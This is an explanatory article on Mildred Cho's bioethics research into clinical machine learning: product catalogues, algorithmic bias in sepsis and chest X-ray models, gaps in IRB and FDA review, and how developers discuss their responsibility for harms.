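# Mildred Cho on governing and overseeing machine learning in clinical care

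## Mildred Cho's work and the products it concerns

Mildred Cho is a bioethicist at Stanford University who studies the ethical and social questions raised by new medical technologies, including genetic testing, gene therapy and artificial intelligence. Much of her recent work examines who builds machine learning software for health care, how it can harm patients, and who checks it before a hospital relies on it. She is Associate Director of Research at the Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics (*Faculty, Affiliate Faculty, and Academic Staff*) and Professor (Research) of Pediatrics and of Medicine (GCBE, *Publications*).

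Cho earned a biology degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1984 and a doctorate in pharmacology at Stanford in 1992, according to ACMG's *Mildred Cho*, a speaker biography from a medical genetics conference. She then moved into health policy, with a fellowship at the University of California, San Francisco, and a post at a veterans' health research center in Palo Alto, according to SXSW's *Mildred Cho*. Her early studies mostly count things, which seems to reflect that background.

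In 2000 she and her colleagues published a review of university rules on financial ties between researchers and companies. They collected 89 conflict-of-interest policies from the 100 US biomedical institutions that had received the most federal research money in 1998. According to Scientific American's *Academic Credibility vs. Industry Cash*, 55 percent of the policies required all faculty to disclose financial interests, while 45 percent required this only of the people running or conducting the research. Only 19 percent set specific limits on what faculty could do, and only 4 percent barred students from company-sponsored work in which their own mentor had a financial stake. The team reviewed written policies, not practice, so a university with few written rules may still have supervised its faculty strictly.

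Three years later Cho turned to gene patents. Her team telephoned 132 directors of US clinical laboratories and asked how patents and licenses had affected their genetic tests. According to the summary in the Berkman Klein Center's *Diagnostic Kits/Effects of patents and licenses*, 53 percent had decided against developing a test because of a patent or license, and a quarter had stopped offering a test after a patent or license holder enforced its rights. Most of the patent holders enforcing their rights were universities or research institutes, and more than half of their patents came from government-sponsored research. The figures come from the directors' own reports, and patients may have been able to get the same test from another laboratory. Still, the survey found commercial pressure in public institutions as well as in companies, some fifteen years before Cho began her research on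 AI developers.

### Her writings on machine learning

Cho has written little about medical AI as sole author. Her main solo piece on the subject is "Rising to the challenge of bias in health care AI", a 2021 commentary in *Nature Medicine* about algorithmic bias, meaning systematically worse predictions or outcomes for some groups of patients. A 2026 solo commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, on how moral responsibility diffuses in very large scientific teams, is about research ethics more generally.

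Cho also makes her argument in joint commentaries. With Nicole Martinez-Martin, a Stanford colleague trained in law and anthropology, she wrote "Bridging the AI Chasm", on whether the norms of evidence-based medicine can make clinical machine learning fair, and an article on "digital simulacra", computer-generated stand-ins for patients and their biology. PhilPeople, an index of philosophical writing, lists both. She also co-wrote a short 2023 call for stronger regulation of AI in biomedicine, whose five authors include David Magnus, another Stanford bioethicist. Some of her other joint papers have far more authors. *Ethical issues in using ambient intelligence in health-care settings* (Martinez-Martin, Luo and colleagues, 2020), about sensors that monitor hospital rooms, has 12. A 2024 framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedical research has 22, so it is weak evidence of what any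 one of them thinks.

Her empirical studies differ in that much of their content is what other people said or did. Ariadne Nichol, then at the Stanford center, is first author on most of them, and Pamela Sankar of the University of Pennsylvania is a co-author on all of them. Nichol, Batten and colleagues (2021), in *A Typology of Existing Machine Learning–Based Predictive Analytic Tools*, catalogued products on the market. The team then interviewed developers, and the resulting papers include Nichol, Sankar and colleagues (2023), *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics*. Most recently, den Braven, Nichol and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for precision medicine*, watched 20 developers design imaginary diabetes software in small groups.

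Several of these papers come from one grant. The Greenwall Foundation, which funds bioethics research, gave Cho $300,607 over 18 months to find out what hinders or helps the development of ethical machine learning for health care. It announced the award in *November 2018* (2018). According to the foundation's *Identifying Potential Barriers to and Enablers of Development of Ethical Machine Learning*, the grant's premise is that many of the people now building medical software are new to health care and may not recognize its ethical pitfalls. The foundation lists four resulting papers: the product catalogue, two papers on developers' views, and the ambient intelligence article.

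The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has funded related work. One grant to Cho, *Integrating Ethics into Machine Learning for Precision Medicine*, began in 2019 and supports research on the values that shape developers' design decisions. Another, *Fairness in Practice*, dates from 2024 and supports planned interviews with about 100 investigators on what "diversity" and "representation" mean when they assemble a dataset.

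### How a prediction tool works and who reviews it

Machine learning predictive analytics (MLPA) is software that learns patterns from health data to predict events such as a patient's deterioration, a return to the hospital or a large bill. Hospitals have long used statistics to make such predictions. Machine learning can draw on larger and more varied electronic health records, and it can find useful variables that no one specified in advance. Cho told Stanford Medicine Magazine, in *Adding ethics to the mix when developing health care AI*, that such efforts are broad because "so much of medicine is about pattern recognition."

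To build a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for example, developers start with the records of past patients and decide what in a record will count as a case. They give the program what the hospital knew about each patient beforehand, such as vital signs, laboratory results and age. The program adjusts its internal weights until its scores separate the patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. The developers then test it on records they had held back. If it does well enough, a hospital connects it to the live record system. The program then recalculates each patient's score as new readings arrive and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and a lower one catches more cases but causes more false alarms. Some tools keep learning from new data once they are in use, while others stay fixed until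 the developer retrains them.

A program of this kind learns from the records of clinicians and billing offices, which don't always show what was wrong with the patient. Stanford Medicine Magazine describes a program from Duke University Hospital that took longer to flag sepsis in Latino children than in white children. Doctors had been slower to diagnose the Latino children, and the software had learned the delay. Nichol and colleagues cite a better-known case, an algorithm from the company Optum that used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how much care they needed. It was biased against Black patients because the health system had spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Either bias could arise without a coding error, because the problem lay in the records or in the choice of what to predict.

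One might expect two American institutions to catch such problems. One is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Its members weigh the risks to participants against the expected benefits and check how researchers will choose participants, obtain consent and protect data. This requirement applies only to research, which US rules define as systematic investigation meant to produce generalizable knowledge. Stanford's IRB therefore reviewed the 2026 study by den Braven and colleagues, in which 20 consenting adults planned software that would never be used, while a hospital that switches on a sepsis alarm as part of its ordinary operations may need no IRB approval.

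The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products, such as drugs and medical devices, rather than studies. Its device rules also cover software as a medical device (SaMD), which is software with its own medical purpose, such as a program that reads brain scans for signs of stroke. Whether a prediction tool counts as a device depends on what it does, and in the late 2010s there was no systematic list of what the tools on the market did.

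### What was on the market in 2019

Nichol and colleagues set out to make that list. They searched the news database LexisNexis, the academic index Web of Knowledge, and the job site Indeed.com, where a company's job postings can reveal a product. The search ran from April 2015, when changes to federal payment rules took effect, to February 2019. A product qualified if its marketing showed that it made health care predictions, used data from electronic health records, aimed mainly to raise quality while cutting costs, and had gone into use at an identifiable US health system or provider. The team excluded scheduling software and products that used only data from outside the record, such as data from wearable devices.

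They identified 106 products from 96 organizations using 1,288 articles and other sources, then sorted the products by the predictions that the sellers advertised. Two researchers independently coded half of the products, and one researcher coded the rest. Of the 106 products, 71 fell into several categories.

| What the product predicts | Products | Typical uses on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Disease onset and progression | 62 | Risk of diabetes, cancer or heart disease; risk of death |
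| Treatment | 48 | Best medication; patients with "gaps in care"; candidates for hospice |
| Cost and utilization | 38 | Future high-cost patients; a patient's Medicare risk score |
| Decompensation and adverse events | 34 | Early warning of sepsis, infection or sudden decline |
| Admissions and readmissions | 33 | Chance of return after discharge; length of stay |

The marketing claims ranged from precise to vague. Dascena, a company with fewer than 50 employees, advertised a sepsis tool called InSight that uses vital signs to forecast a patient's condition four hours ahead. Other sellers promised to find "untreated" or "undertreated" patients without explaining either word. Nearly all the products designed to find gaps in care also predicted cost or utilization. One seller offered to find people "likely going to be overmedicalized" in their last six to twelve months of life. That prediction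 could help patients who want to avoid aggressive treatment at the end of life, but it could also be used to save money at the expense of patients who want such treatment. The marketing doesn't make clear how a customer would use it.

Of the 96 organizations on the list, 82 were software companies, 68 of which specialized in health care, and 14 were hospitals, health systems and insurers. Fifteen of the 96 chief executives held a clinical degree. In 34 organizations, the team found no clinician among the top executives or on the board. Nichol and colleagues see this as a reason to be cautious about oversight that relies on a company's internal culture, an approach the FDA was exploring at the time. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since a company can employ clinicians on its design teams without having one on its board.

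Demand for these products comes partly from the way the US government pays hospitals. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs public insurance for older people and oversees it for people on low incomes, has been moving away from paying a fee for each service. Under its Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, CMS cuts payments to hospitals where too many patients with certain conditions make an unplanned return within 30 days. A hospital that can predict which patients are likely to return can direct its follow-up calls and home visits to them. Of the 33 products in the admissions category, 21 were advertised as making this prediction. The Midas Readmission Penalty Forecaster, from the large information technology firm Conduent, estimates the penalty itself for six groups of patients, including those with heart failure, pneumonia or a new hip or knee.

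Other payment rules work similarly. With a bundled payment, CMS sets one price for a whole episode of care, so the hospital gains if the patient recovers at low cost and loses if complications follow. When CMS adjusts a fixed payment for how sick the patients are, providers benefit financially from knowing and documenting their patients' risk scores. Waystar, whose platform ranks patients by risk and cost, also sold help finding claims that a provider had "undercoded" and could bill at a higher rate.

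Nichol and colleagues conclude that the market is increasingly responding to CMS policy. They point out that CMS had introduced bundled payments for diabetes, cancer and cardiovascular disease, the conditions that products named most often. The readmission products strongly support this conclusion, and the Conduent forecaster could hardly exist without the penalty. The match on diseases is weaker evidence, because diabetes, cancer and heart disease are common and expensive under any payment system. The team also included cost-cutting in its selection criteria and started its search at a change in payment rules, so the sample was bound to favor products with a financial purpose.

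The catalogue shows what companies were advertising up to early 2019. It does not establish whether the products did what the sellers claimed or how often hospitals used them, and it probably misses many tools that hospitals, universities and insurers built for themselves and never sold. It also predates the spread of generative AI in clinics. By mid-2025, Stanford Health Care had surveyed 2,202 patients, in a study on GCBE's list, about software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the doctor's notes. Such software would not have qualified for the catalogue because it does not predict anything about the patient.

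### Why many of these tools fall outside device review

The main reason is the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, in which Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers administrative support for a health care facility, which puts much of the software that forecasts costs, penalties or bed use outside FDA review. Another covers software that gives a clinician recommendations about a patient, provided that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. This second exclusion does not cover programs that analyze medical images or signals from monitoring equipment, so a program that reads a heart monitor's trace is hard to place outside FDA review.

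Many products fall between those two. A model that suggests a medication from the patient's record might be exempt from review if the doctor can see the reasons for its suggestion. But Nichol and colleagues describe the opacity of MLPA models as one of the main obstacles to evaluating them, and the argument for an exemption is weak if the doctor cannot see those reasons. The catalogue did not sort products by regulatory status, so it doesn't show how many of the 106 had gone through FDA review.

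Nichol and colleagues also note that the FDA's methods suit a finished product, whereas software that changes as it takes in new data has no obvious final version to examine. The problem is greatest for tools that keep learning after release, and it is seldom clear from marketing material which ones do. A hospital can thus buy a cost-prediction tool and use it on patients as routine business without review by either an IRB or the FDA.

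## Research ethics, institutional review and the evidence a clinical model needs

Hospitals could close this gap by treating the development and testing of a clinical model as research, so that an ethics committee would examine it before it affected anyone's care. McCradden, Anderson and colleagues (2022) set out a plan for this in *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning*. All seven authors hold posts at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, and they think existing ethics committees can do this review if the committees adapt. The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the plan with a group of replies, including one by Martinez-Martin and Cho.

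### From stored records to a clinical trial

In the first of the plan's three stages, which McCradden and colleagues call "exploratory, hypothesis-generating data access," developers search stored patient records for a pattern that might be worth turning into a tool. Nobody's care changes, so the immediate risk to patients is mostly a loss of privacy. The plan manages this stage through data governance, meaning rules on who may use which records and for what purpose. In another of the replies, *Broadening the Ethical Scope*, Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022) object that such rules are not yet standard practice.

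The ethics statement of *Machine learning-based clinical decision support for infection risk prediction* shows how review of this kind of work usually goes. The researchers trained a model on stored hospital records without asking each patient for consent, on the stated grounds that the project did not affect care, posed no more than minimal risk, and used a dataset containing no protected health information. Those are good reasons for not seeking consent from thousands of former patients, but they have no bearing on whether the records describe every group of patients equally well, which matters a great deal later on.

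The second stage is a silent period. The model runs on live data from current patients, but clinicians do not see its predictions. The team compares the predictions with what happens. This matters because a model can do well on old records and badly in a working hospital. Martinez-Martin and colleagues, in their paper on hospital sensors, call this change in performance "domain shift" and give the example of a video algorithm that fails in a room with an unfamiliar layout. A committee reviewing a silent trial would also have to decide what the team should do if the model flags a patient who seems to be in danger and whom no one has noticed.

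In the third stage, prospective clinical evaluation, clinicians use the tool and researchers measure how it affects care. The moral justification is equipoise, which means uncertainty among experts about whether patients do better with or without the tool. If experts already knew which was better, it would be wrong to give some patients the worse option for the sake of a study. The plan allows designs ranging from observational studies to controlled trials, and a project can use one stage without the others. This flexibility makes the plan easier to adopt, but it leaves each committee to decide how much evidence is enough for a given tool.

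This last stage addresses the "AI chasm", the gap between a model that performs well on stored data and one shown to help patients. An accurate sepsis alarm does no good if it goes off after the doctor has started antibiotics, or so often that nurses stop looking. Martinez-Martin and colleagues similarly say of sensors that an algorithm usually does patients no good until someone connects its output to an action. In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues treat the software and the people and procedures around it as one system to assess.

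### How biased care becomes biased data

The three stages are good at detecting models that fail on new patients, but less reliable at detecting models that repeat the mistakes of the doctors they learned from, as the Duke sepsis program did with Latino children.

Suppose two children develop sepsis at 8:00 a.m., and doctors diagnose the white child at 10:00 and the Latino child at noon. The developers need to tell the program when each case began. If they use the time of diagnosis, the same vital signs at 10:30 are labeled "sepsis" for the white child and "not yet sepsis" for the Latino child. With enough cases like these, the program learns to flag sepsis later in children who resemble the second child. This may happen even if the data has no field for ethnicity, since language or home address can carry much of the same information. If doctors then rely on the program's late alarms, the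 next set of records will contain the delay as well.

Testing the program on held-back records would not reveal the problem, because those records contain the same late diagnoses. A silent trial would also miss it if the team treated the doctors' diagnosis as the right answer. To find the bias, the team would have to compare groups using a sign of illness that does not depend on when a doctor suspected it, such as blood tests done on a fixed schedule. A committee can ask for that comparison only if its members know that the time of diagnosis is a doubtful measure.

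Cho's 2021 *Nature Medicine* commentary on bias appeared in the same month as a large study of underdiagnosis, which it probably discusses. In that study, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models to read chest X-rays from three public collections, first separately and then combined into a set of 707,626 images. For each group of patients, they measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of people with a disease whom the model labeled as having "no finding."

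| Collection | Images | Patients | Sex with more underdiagnosis | Age group with most underdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 371,858 | 65,079 | Female | 0–20 |
| CheXpert | 223,648 | 64,740 | Female | 20–40 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 30,805 | Male | Over 80 |

The models did well on the usual overall measure, scoring between 0.81 and 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers saw differences only when they split the results by group. In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection that recorded race and insurance, the models more often missed disease in Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two such groups were often underdiagnosed at even higher rates. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher underdiagnosis rate than white women.

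Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. The models leaned toward classifying these patients as healthy. If the models had simply been less accurate for smaller groups, they should have produced more false alarms as well as more missed disease.

The third collection goes against the pattern, but it is the weakest evidence of the three. Its test set had only 37 usable images for estimating the rate in patients over 80, and it came from a research hospital that admits people because they have an illness under study. A more serious problem is that the labels across the collections came from software that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and no one had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. Some of the measured gap could therefore come from label errors. The researchers also trained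 the models themselves, so the study does not measure how any commercial product treats patients.

Even with perfect labels, a committee would have to decide what it meant by fair. When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured what share of the patients labeled healthy were in fact ill, the gaps tended to follow a different pattern, favoring women over men and the young over the old. Few young patients are sick, so a "no finding" label is more often right for them, even though the model misses a larger share of those who are sick. The researchers chose to judge the model by the share of sick patients it misses because a missed disease can delay treatment. That choice seems right for a tool that decides whom a doctor sees first.

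Unequal error rates between groups are also hard to fix. Developers could set a different threshold for each group, but combining race, sex, age and insurance requires many more thresholds, and some of the combined groups are too small for a reliable estimate. Making the error rates equal can also mean deliberately making the model worse for one group. Newer technology has not removed the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a model that learns from images and text together had a gap of around 20 percent in the underdiagnosis rate between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

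### Can evidence-based medicine make a model fair?

Martinez-Martin and Cho ask whether evidence-based medicine (EBM) can secure representation and fairness in the subtitle of "Bridging the AI Chasm", their reply to McCradden and colleagues. EBM bases care on graded evidence, with controlled trials near the top. It helps to treat representation and fairness separately, because achieving the first does not guarantee the second.

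Representation means that the patients in a study resemble the patients its results will affect. A trial without it can still produce a sound average. Hispanic patients account for about 6 percent of the images in MIMIC-CXR. A trial of 1,000 people with the same mix would include about 64 Hispanic patients, perhaps 30 of them women. The tool could help the 1,000 on average but harm those 30, and the trial would probably be too small to detect the harm. EBM's familiar but costly remedy is to recruit more people from the groups at risk and report their results separately.

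Fairness is harder, as the Duke case shows. Adding the records of another thousand Latino children would have improved representation, but if their doctors had also diagnosed them late, the program would have learned the delay more firmly. A controlled trial could reveal the harm if it measured an outcome such as survival or organ failure in each group. A trial that measured only how well the alarm agreed with doctors would rank high as evidence and still miss the bias. Evidence-based medicine can therefore help with fairness, but only after someone has asked whether the outcome itself is affected by the bias being tested for.

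More than one reply raised this worry. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *Ethics Core Members Pen Guest Editorial for AJOB Focus on Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the replies included criticism of "the insufficiency of current ethics and regulatory solutions" for communities at higher risk of bias.

"What's really lacking in AI right now are standards for evaluating data quality," Cho told Stanford Medicine Magazine. She then asked what it means for an AI tool to be safe and effective in health care. The chest X-ray study supports her point about data quality. Other researchers widely used the study's large collections, yet nobody had tested the labels group by group. A standard for data quality could require that test before anyone trained a clinical model on the collection.

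The magazine also quotes Peter Washington, a computer scientist who took part in Cho's ethics training as a Stanford graduate student. Washington recommends fairness metrics, which are measures of how a model's performance differs between groups, and says that a developer can calculate them with a few lines of code if the demographic data exist. But two of the three chest X-ray collections recorded only age and sex, so code alone could not have shown how a model trained on them performed for Black patients. Collecting more demographic data, however, means holding more personal information about each patient.

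### Consent and transparency in a monitored room

The conflict between learning enough about patients and leaving them alone is greatest where hospitals collect data continuously. Martinez-Martin and colleagues discuss cameras, microphones and other sensors that can be used to check whether staff wash their hands, assess a surgeon's skill or detect a frail patient getting out of bed. Because the paper has so many authors, it is better evidence that Cho accepts its position than that she devised it.

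Such a system records visitors, nurses and students as well as patients. To train it, people may have to watch hours of video and mark the moment when each patient starts to leave the bed. Once the system is running, they may need to watch more video to find out why it failed. Martinez-Martin and colleagues therefore treat privacy as more than control over information. A patient may not mind a hospital holding data about how they walk, but may mind very much if a stranger can see them using the toilet. That patient could also care whether a person or only an algorithm is watching, and at what stage.

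Some design choices that reduce the intrusion have drawbacks. A thermal camera, for example, hides people's identities but may miss the movement the researchers want to study. The paper advises researchers to ask the people concerned which trade-off they would accept, because the answer isn't obvious. Some may object more to a recording of their conversations than to a picture of them, and many seem willing to share personal data if they believe it will benefit science.

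US privacy law offers researchers a way around consent. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a research study that uses identifiable health information needs the patient's consent or an official waiver, but the law does not restrict the use of de-identified information. There are two ways to de-identify data:

- With the "safe harbor" method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, dates, voice prints and full-face photographs. This may be impossible for video of a hospital room.
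- With "expert determination", a specialist certifies that the risk of anyone identifying a patient is very small. Strict controls can help to meet this test, for example if the people marking the video work at a secure terminal where they cannot copy images or compare them with an internet search.

Martinez-Martin and colleagues prefer the second method where accurate assurances matter, although it usually costs more. They also warn that neither method completely removes the risk of patients being identified, because large online databases make it easier to work out whose records they are. Patients may also not know what a hospital could predict about their health by combining temperature, breathing and voice. A consent form that lists only the sensors would omit these predictions, which many people would most want to know about.

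Transparency toward patients thus mainly means telling them who collects what information, who looks at it and what they can infer from it. Hospitals need different information. Cho told the magazine that hospitals will find it easier to use a tool appropriately if its developers are open about its strengths, weaknesses and best uses. A hospital could act on that without understanding the model's internal calculations. For instance, if a developer disclosed that a model had been trained only on data from adults, a children's hospital would know to test it first or not use it.

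In their 2023 article on digital simulacra, Cho and Martinez-Martin returned to the representation of patients. Gregg, a political theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, discusses their article in *AI-Based Medical Solutions Can Threaten Physicians’ Ethical Obligations Only If Allowed* (2023). By his account, they distinguish two ways medicine can represent a human being, one of which is technical, through a digital model. In his title, he replies that such tools threaten doctors' ethical obligations only if someone allows them to. That is true but incomplete, and it makes it more important to ask who would allow it.

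### What an ethics committee does not reach

An IRB reviews only research, and hospitals often class a new tool as quality improvement instead. A team could install the same sensor under either classification. Martinez-Martin and colleagues point out that the classification determines which rules on privacy and consent apply.

The boundary between research and quality improvement is hard to draw in practice. Island Health, a health authority in British Columbia, gives its staff a screening tool that scores a project as one or the other. The authority warns staff that the score is not an official exemption from ethics review, and tells teams with AI projects to consult one of its ethics offices. It also reminds them that most journals want proof of some ethical evaluation before they publish findings from human data. That gives academics a reason to seek review, but has little influence on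 a company that never intends to publish.

De-identified data create a second gap in review, because US research rules generally do not treat a study of existing records as human subjects research if the researchers cannot readily tell whose records they are. Much of the first stage of McCradden and colleagues' plan can therefore proceed without full IRB review, even though developers choose at that stage what the model will predict and whose records it will use. When a committee reviews the silent trial, years may have passed since developers made the kind of choice that caused the trouble at Duke.

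Levi and colleagues observe that the review requirement covers publicly funded research, while private funds pay for most development of clinical machine learning. Some privately funded work is still reviewed, because the FDA requires IRB review of clinical trials of the products it regulates, whoever pays for them, and many universities review all their human research. But a company that builds a model from data it already holds, for a use the FDA does not regulate, may face no outside review. Some companies have their own committees. In the infection study, an internal committee at the health technology company Philips approved the use of one of the datasets. Such a committee may be careful, but the company it belongs to has an interest in the result.

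Even where an IRB has full authority, federal rules tell it to leave out the long-range effects of applying the knowledge that a study produces. Levi and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which patients will have serious complications, which an insurer might later use to deny them coverage. The patients in the study might come to no harm, and the committee could properly approve it. (Stanford's ethics and society review, which Levi and colleagues helped to create, looks at risks of this kind.)

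Committees may also concentrate on familiar questions. *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics*, a review of published work drawn mostly from health care, found that evaluations of AI often centered on privacy and data governance, and argues that validity, explainability and transparency deserve equal attention. A committee that checked only privacy could have approved the Duke program without noticing anything wrong.

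These are reasons to improve the committees rather than give up on them. *Governing AI-Driven Health Research* (Friesen, Douglas-Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined the difficulties IRBs face in companies and universities and recommended ways to adapt the boards. Some of that work is under way. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research* (2025) offers guidance for reviewing clinical research that involves AI, and its task force included staff from Mayo Clinic, Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind and drug companies. In Canada, the CW REB's *Research Ethics Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Application Submission Checklist* (2026) is mainly for teams developing algorithms not yet on the market or incorporating such tools into clinical decisions. It cautions that the ethical uses of AI extend well beyond what the board reviews.

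McCradden and colleagues' plan works best for a hospital that builds its own model and wants to study it. When a hospital buys a finished product for routine use, it is up to the managers to insist on a silent period or a trial before they sign the contract. But they may be buying the tool to save money, and each month of testing delays the savings.

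## Regulation, commercial incentives and the responsibility of developers

When a hospital buys a prediction tool and doesn't test it, its patients depend largely on how careful the developers were. Cho and her co-authors doubt that this is enough. In their 2023 interview study, Nichol and colleagues argue that US regulators have been moving from judging products toward judging how companies make them. This kind of oversight depends on self-regulation, in which companies and developers find and correct the harms of their own products. That can work only if developers accept the job and know how to do it. The harms will persist if developers see the causes as an unavoidable part of health care or business, or as somebody else's problem.

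The claim about regulators was more accurate in 2019, when the interviews began, than it is now.

### From trusted companies to approved changes

The FDA normally reviews a device before sale and again after a significant change, which is awkward for a developer who wants to retrain a sepsis model every few months. In 2017 the agency began a pilot with nine companies to test an alternative called software precertification (Pre-Cert). Under Pre-Cert, the FDA would certify companies and their internal processes rather than individual devices and apps, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances*.

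Under Pre-Cert, the FDA would first appraise a company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence". It would then decide whether a particular product needed review before sale, streamline any review it did need, and check how the product performed in real use, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes. A company the agency trusted might therefore have sold some products with no prior review.

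The pilot ended in September 2022 without becoming a permanent program. According to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, the FDA conceded that it lacked the legal authority to create the program it had first imagined and would need Congress to act.

A narrower idea lasted, called the predetermined change control plan. When a company applies to sell a device, it can describe the changes it expects to make later, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The maker of a sepsis alarm, for instance, might plan to retrain it twice a year and release the new version only if it misses no more cases than the old one in any group of patients. Extending the alarm from adults to children would probably fall outside the plan and need a new application.

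The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The current guidance on plans for AI devices dates from August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance covers all three main routes to market and explains when a change still requires a new submission.

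A change control plan relies much less on trust in the company than Pre-Cert did, because the FDA examines a specific device and a specific list of changes. The company still runs the tests and decides whether an update has passed, so this is self-regulation within limits the agency has approved. In a study published in November 2023, more than a year after the Pre-Cert pilot ended, Nichol and colleagues described the process-based approach as nascent, contentious and incompletely authorized.

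### The rules in late 2026

In January 2025 the FDA issued 67-page draft guidance on managing AI devices from design through clinical use. It covers risks, data and the user interface, and gives examples of the documents a company should submit (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). Almost two years later, it still seems to be a draft. The FDA put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026, then moved it to the top list for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even final guidance of this kind contains recommendations, not binding rules.

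Regulation of generative AI is further behind. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that ranks the risk of a generative tool by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. As Covington points out, the paper does not settle which tools count as devices or how much evidence each level of risk requires. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if companies monitored their products closely afterward. That would again move some of the burden of finding harm from the regulator to the companies, a shift that worries Cho's group.

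The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it changes no policy. It also leaves open whether the agency already has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses, the problem that stopped Pre-Cert. The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centers build and use themselves. He thinks the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

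None of this affects most of the products Cho's team studied because, as Nichol and colleagues note, only a relatively small subset of prediction tools qualifies as medical devices. The best evidence that US oversight relies on self-regulation is therefore the number of tools the FDA doesn't review, rather than how it reviews the others. For the unreviewed tools, developers' views of their own responsibility matter a great deal.

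### What developers said about harm

Between July 2019 and July 2020 the team interviewed 40 of the 76 people it had contacted. They worked at 15 US organizations, which the team picked from its earlier catalogue to cover a range of sizes and types. Of the 40 interviewees, 29 worked for software companies that specialize in health care, 16 were senior managers and four had medical degrees.

Cho had suspected that developers might not know the risks of their products, but she told Stanford Medicine Magazine that she was surprised by how many they named. Some worried that private information could leak, or that a model could wrongly rank a patient as low risk and leave them untreated. One cited the research on racial bias in the Optum algorithm. Others described risks to hospitals as a whole, such as doctors losing skills, staff no longer responding to alarms, and managers spending money on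 tools that never prove useful.

Several developers blamed these harms on the opacity of models, which can predict well without anyone knowing why. Others blamed the records, which come in many formats and sit in separate systems. One said this mess makes it easy to miss that "you've just overfitted a model to a big pile of garbage", meaning that the model has learned the quirks of bad data. The developers also criticized their own industry for its hype and for "failing forward", the belief that mistakes are a normal and acceptable part of innovation. One said that in medicine "you're not allowed to fail with people."

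The developers disagreed much more about who should act. One developer's team accepted worse performance to make its work "very transparent", so that outsiders could check it. Others described repeatedly involving clinicians in the design. But some said that the benefits justified the risks, or that the clinician using the tool was the safeguard, and one thought that clinicians should understand the details of any algorithm they use. Some looked to regulation, although the developers as a group knew little about the relevant law.

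Developers were passing responsibility to people who often could not take it. Their faith in clinicians is hard to reconcile with the rest of the interviews. Doctors can't easily catch the errors of a model that its own developers cannot explain, and they are even less likely to after losing skills or learning to ignore alarms. Relying on regulation has a similar weakness because the FDA does not review most of these tools.

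The study shows that these attitudes exist, but not how common they are. People who agree to an hour-long interview with bioethicists may be more thoughtful than their colleagues. The team found no personal or company characteristic associated with a better grasp of the harms, though 40 people may be too few to reveal one.

### Taking and avoiding responsibility

Many developers brought up responsibility, although the interviewers had not asked about it directly. In *Not in my AI*, Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022) went back to the transcripts to examine how developers discussed it. The researchers borrowed the term "moral disengagement" from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who used it to explain how people can act unethically without feeling guilty. They found eight ways in which developers distanced themselves from harm.

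| What the developer plays down | The team's label | The reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | No difference | Machine learning is no more harmful in health care than elsewhere |
| Risk | Status quo is worse | Doctors' unaided judgment is more dangerous |
| Risk | Risks justified by benefits | Medicine has too much to gain |
| Risk | Not in my AI | Bias is a problem for other kinds of product |
| Responsibility | ML doesn't make decisions | The clinician has the final say |
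| Responsibility | Off-label use | Harm comes from what customers do with the product |
| Responsibility | Not my job | The problem is outside my role or expertise |
| Responsibility | Regulation prevents harms | The law already forbids it |

Other developers accepted responsibility. One talked about algorithms that decide insurance claims, where whoever tunes the algorithm chooses between denying some valid claims and paying some invalid ones. Managers often don't understand the measures, so the choice falls to a data scientist, who has "tremendous powers here". This developer preferred to see claims paid. Another had steered a separate analytics team away from predicting cost, the choice of outcome that made the Optum algorithm biased.

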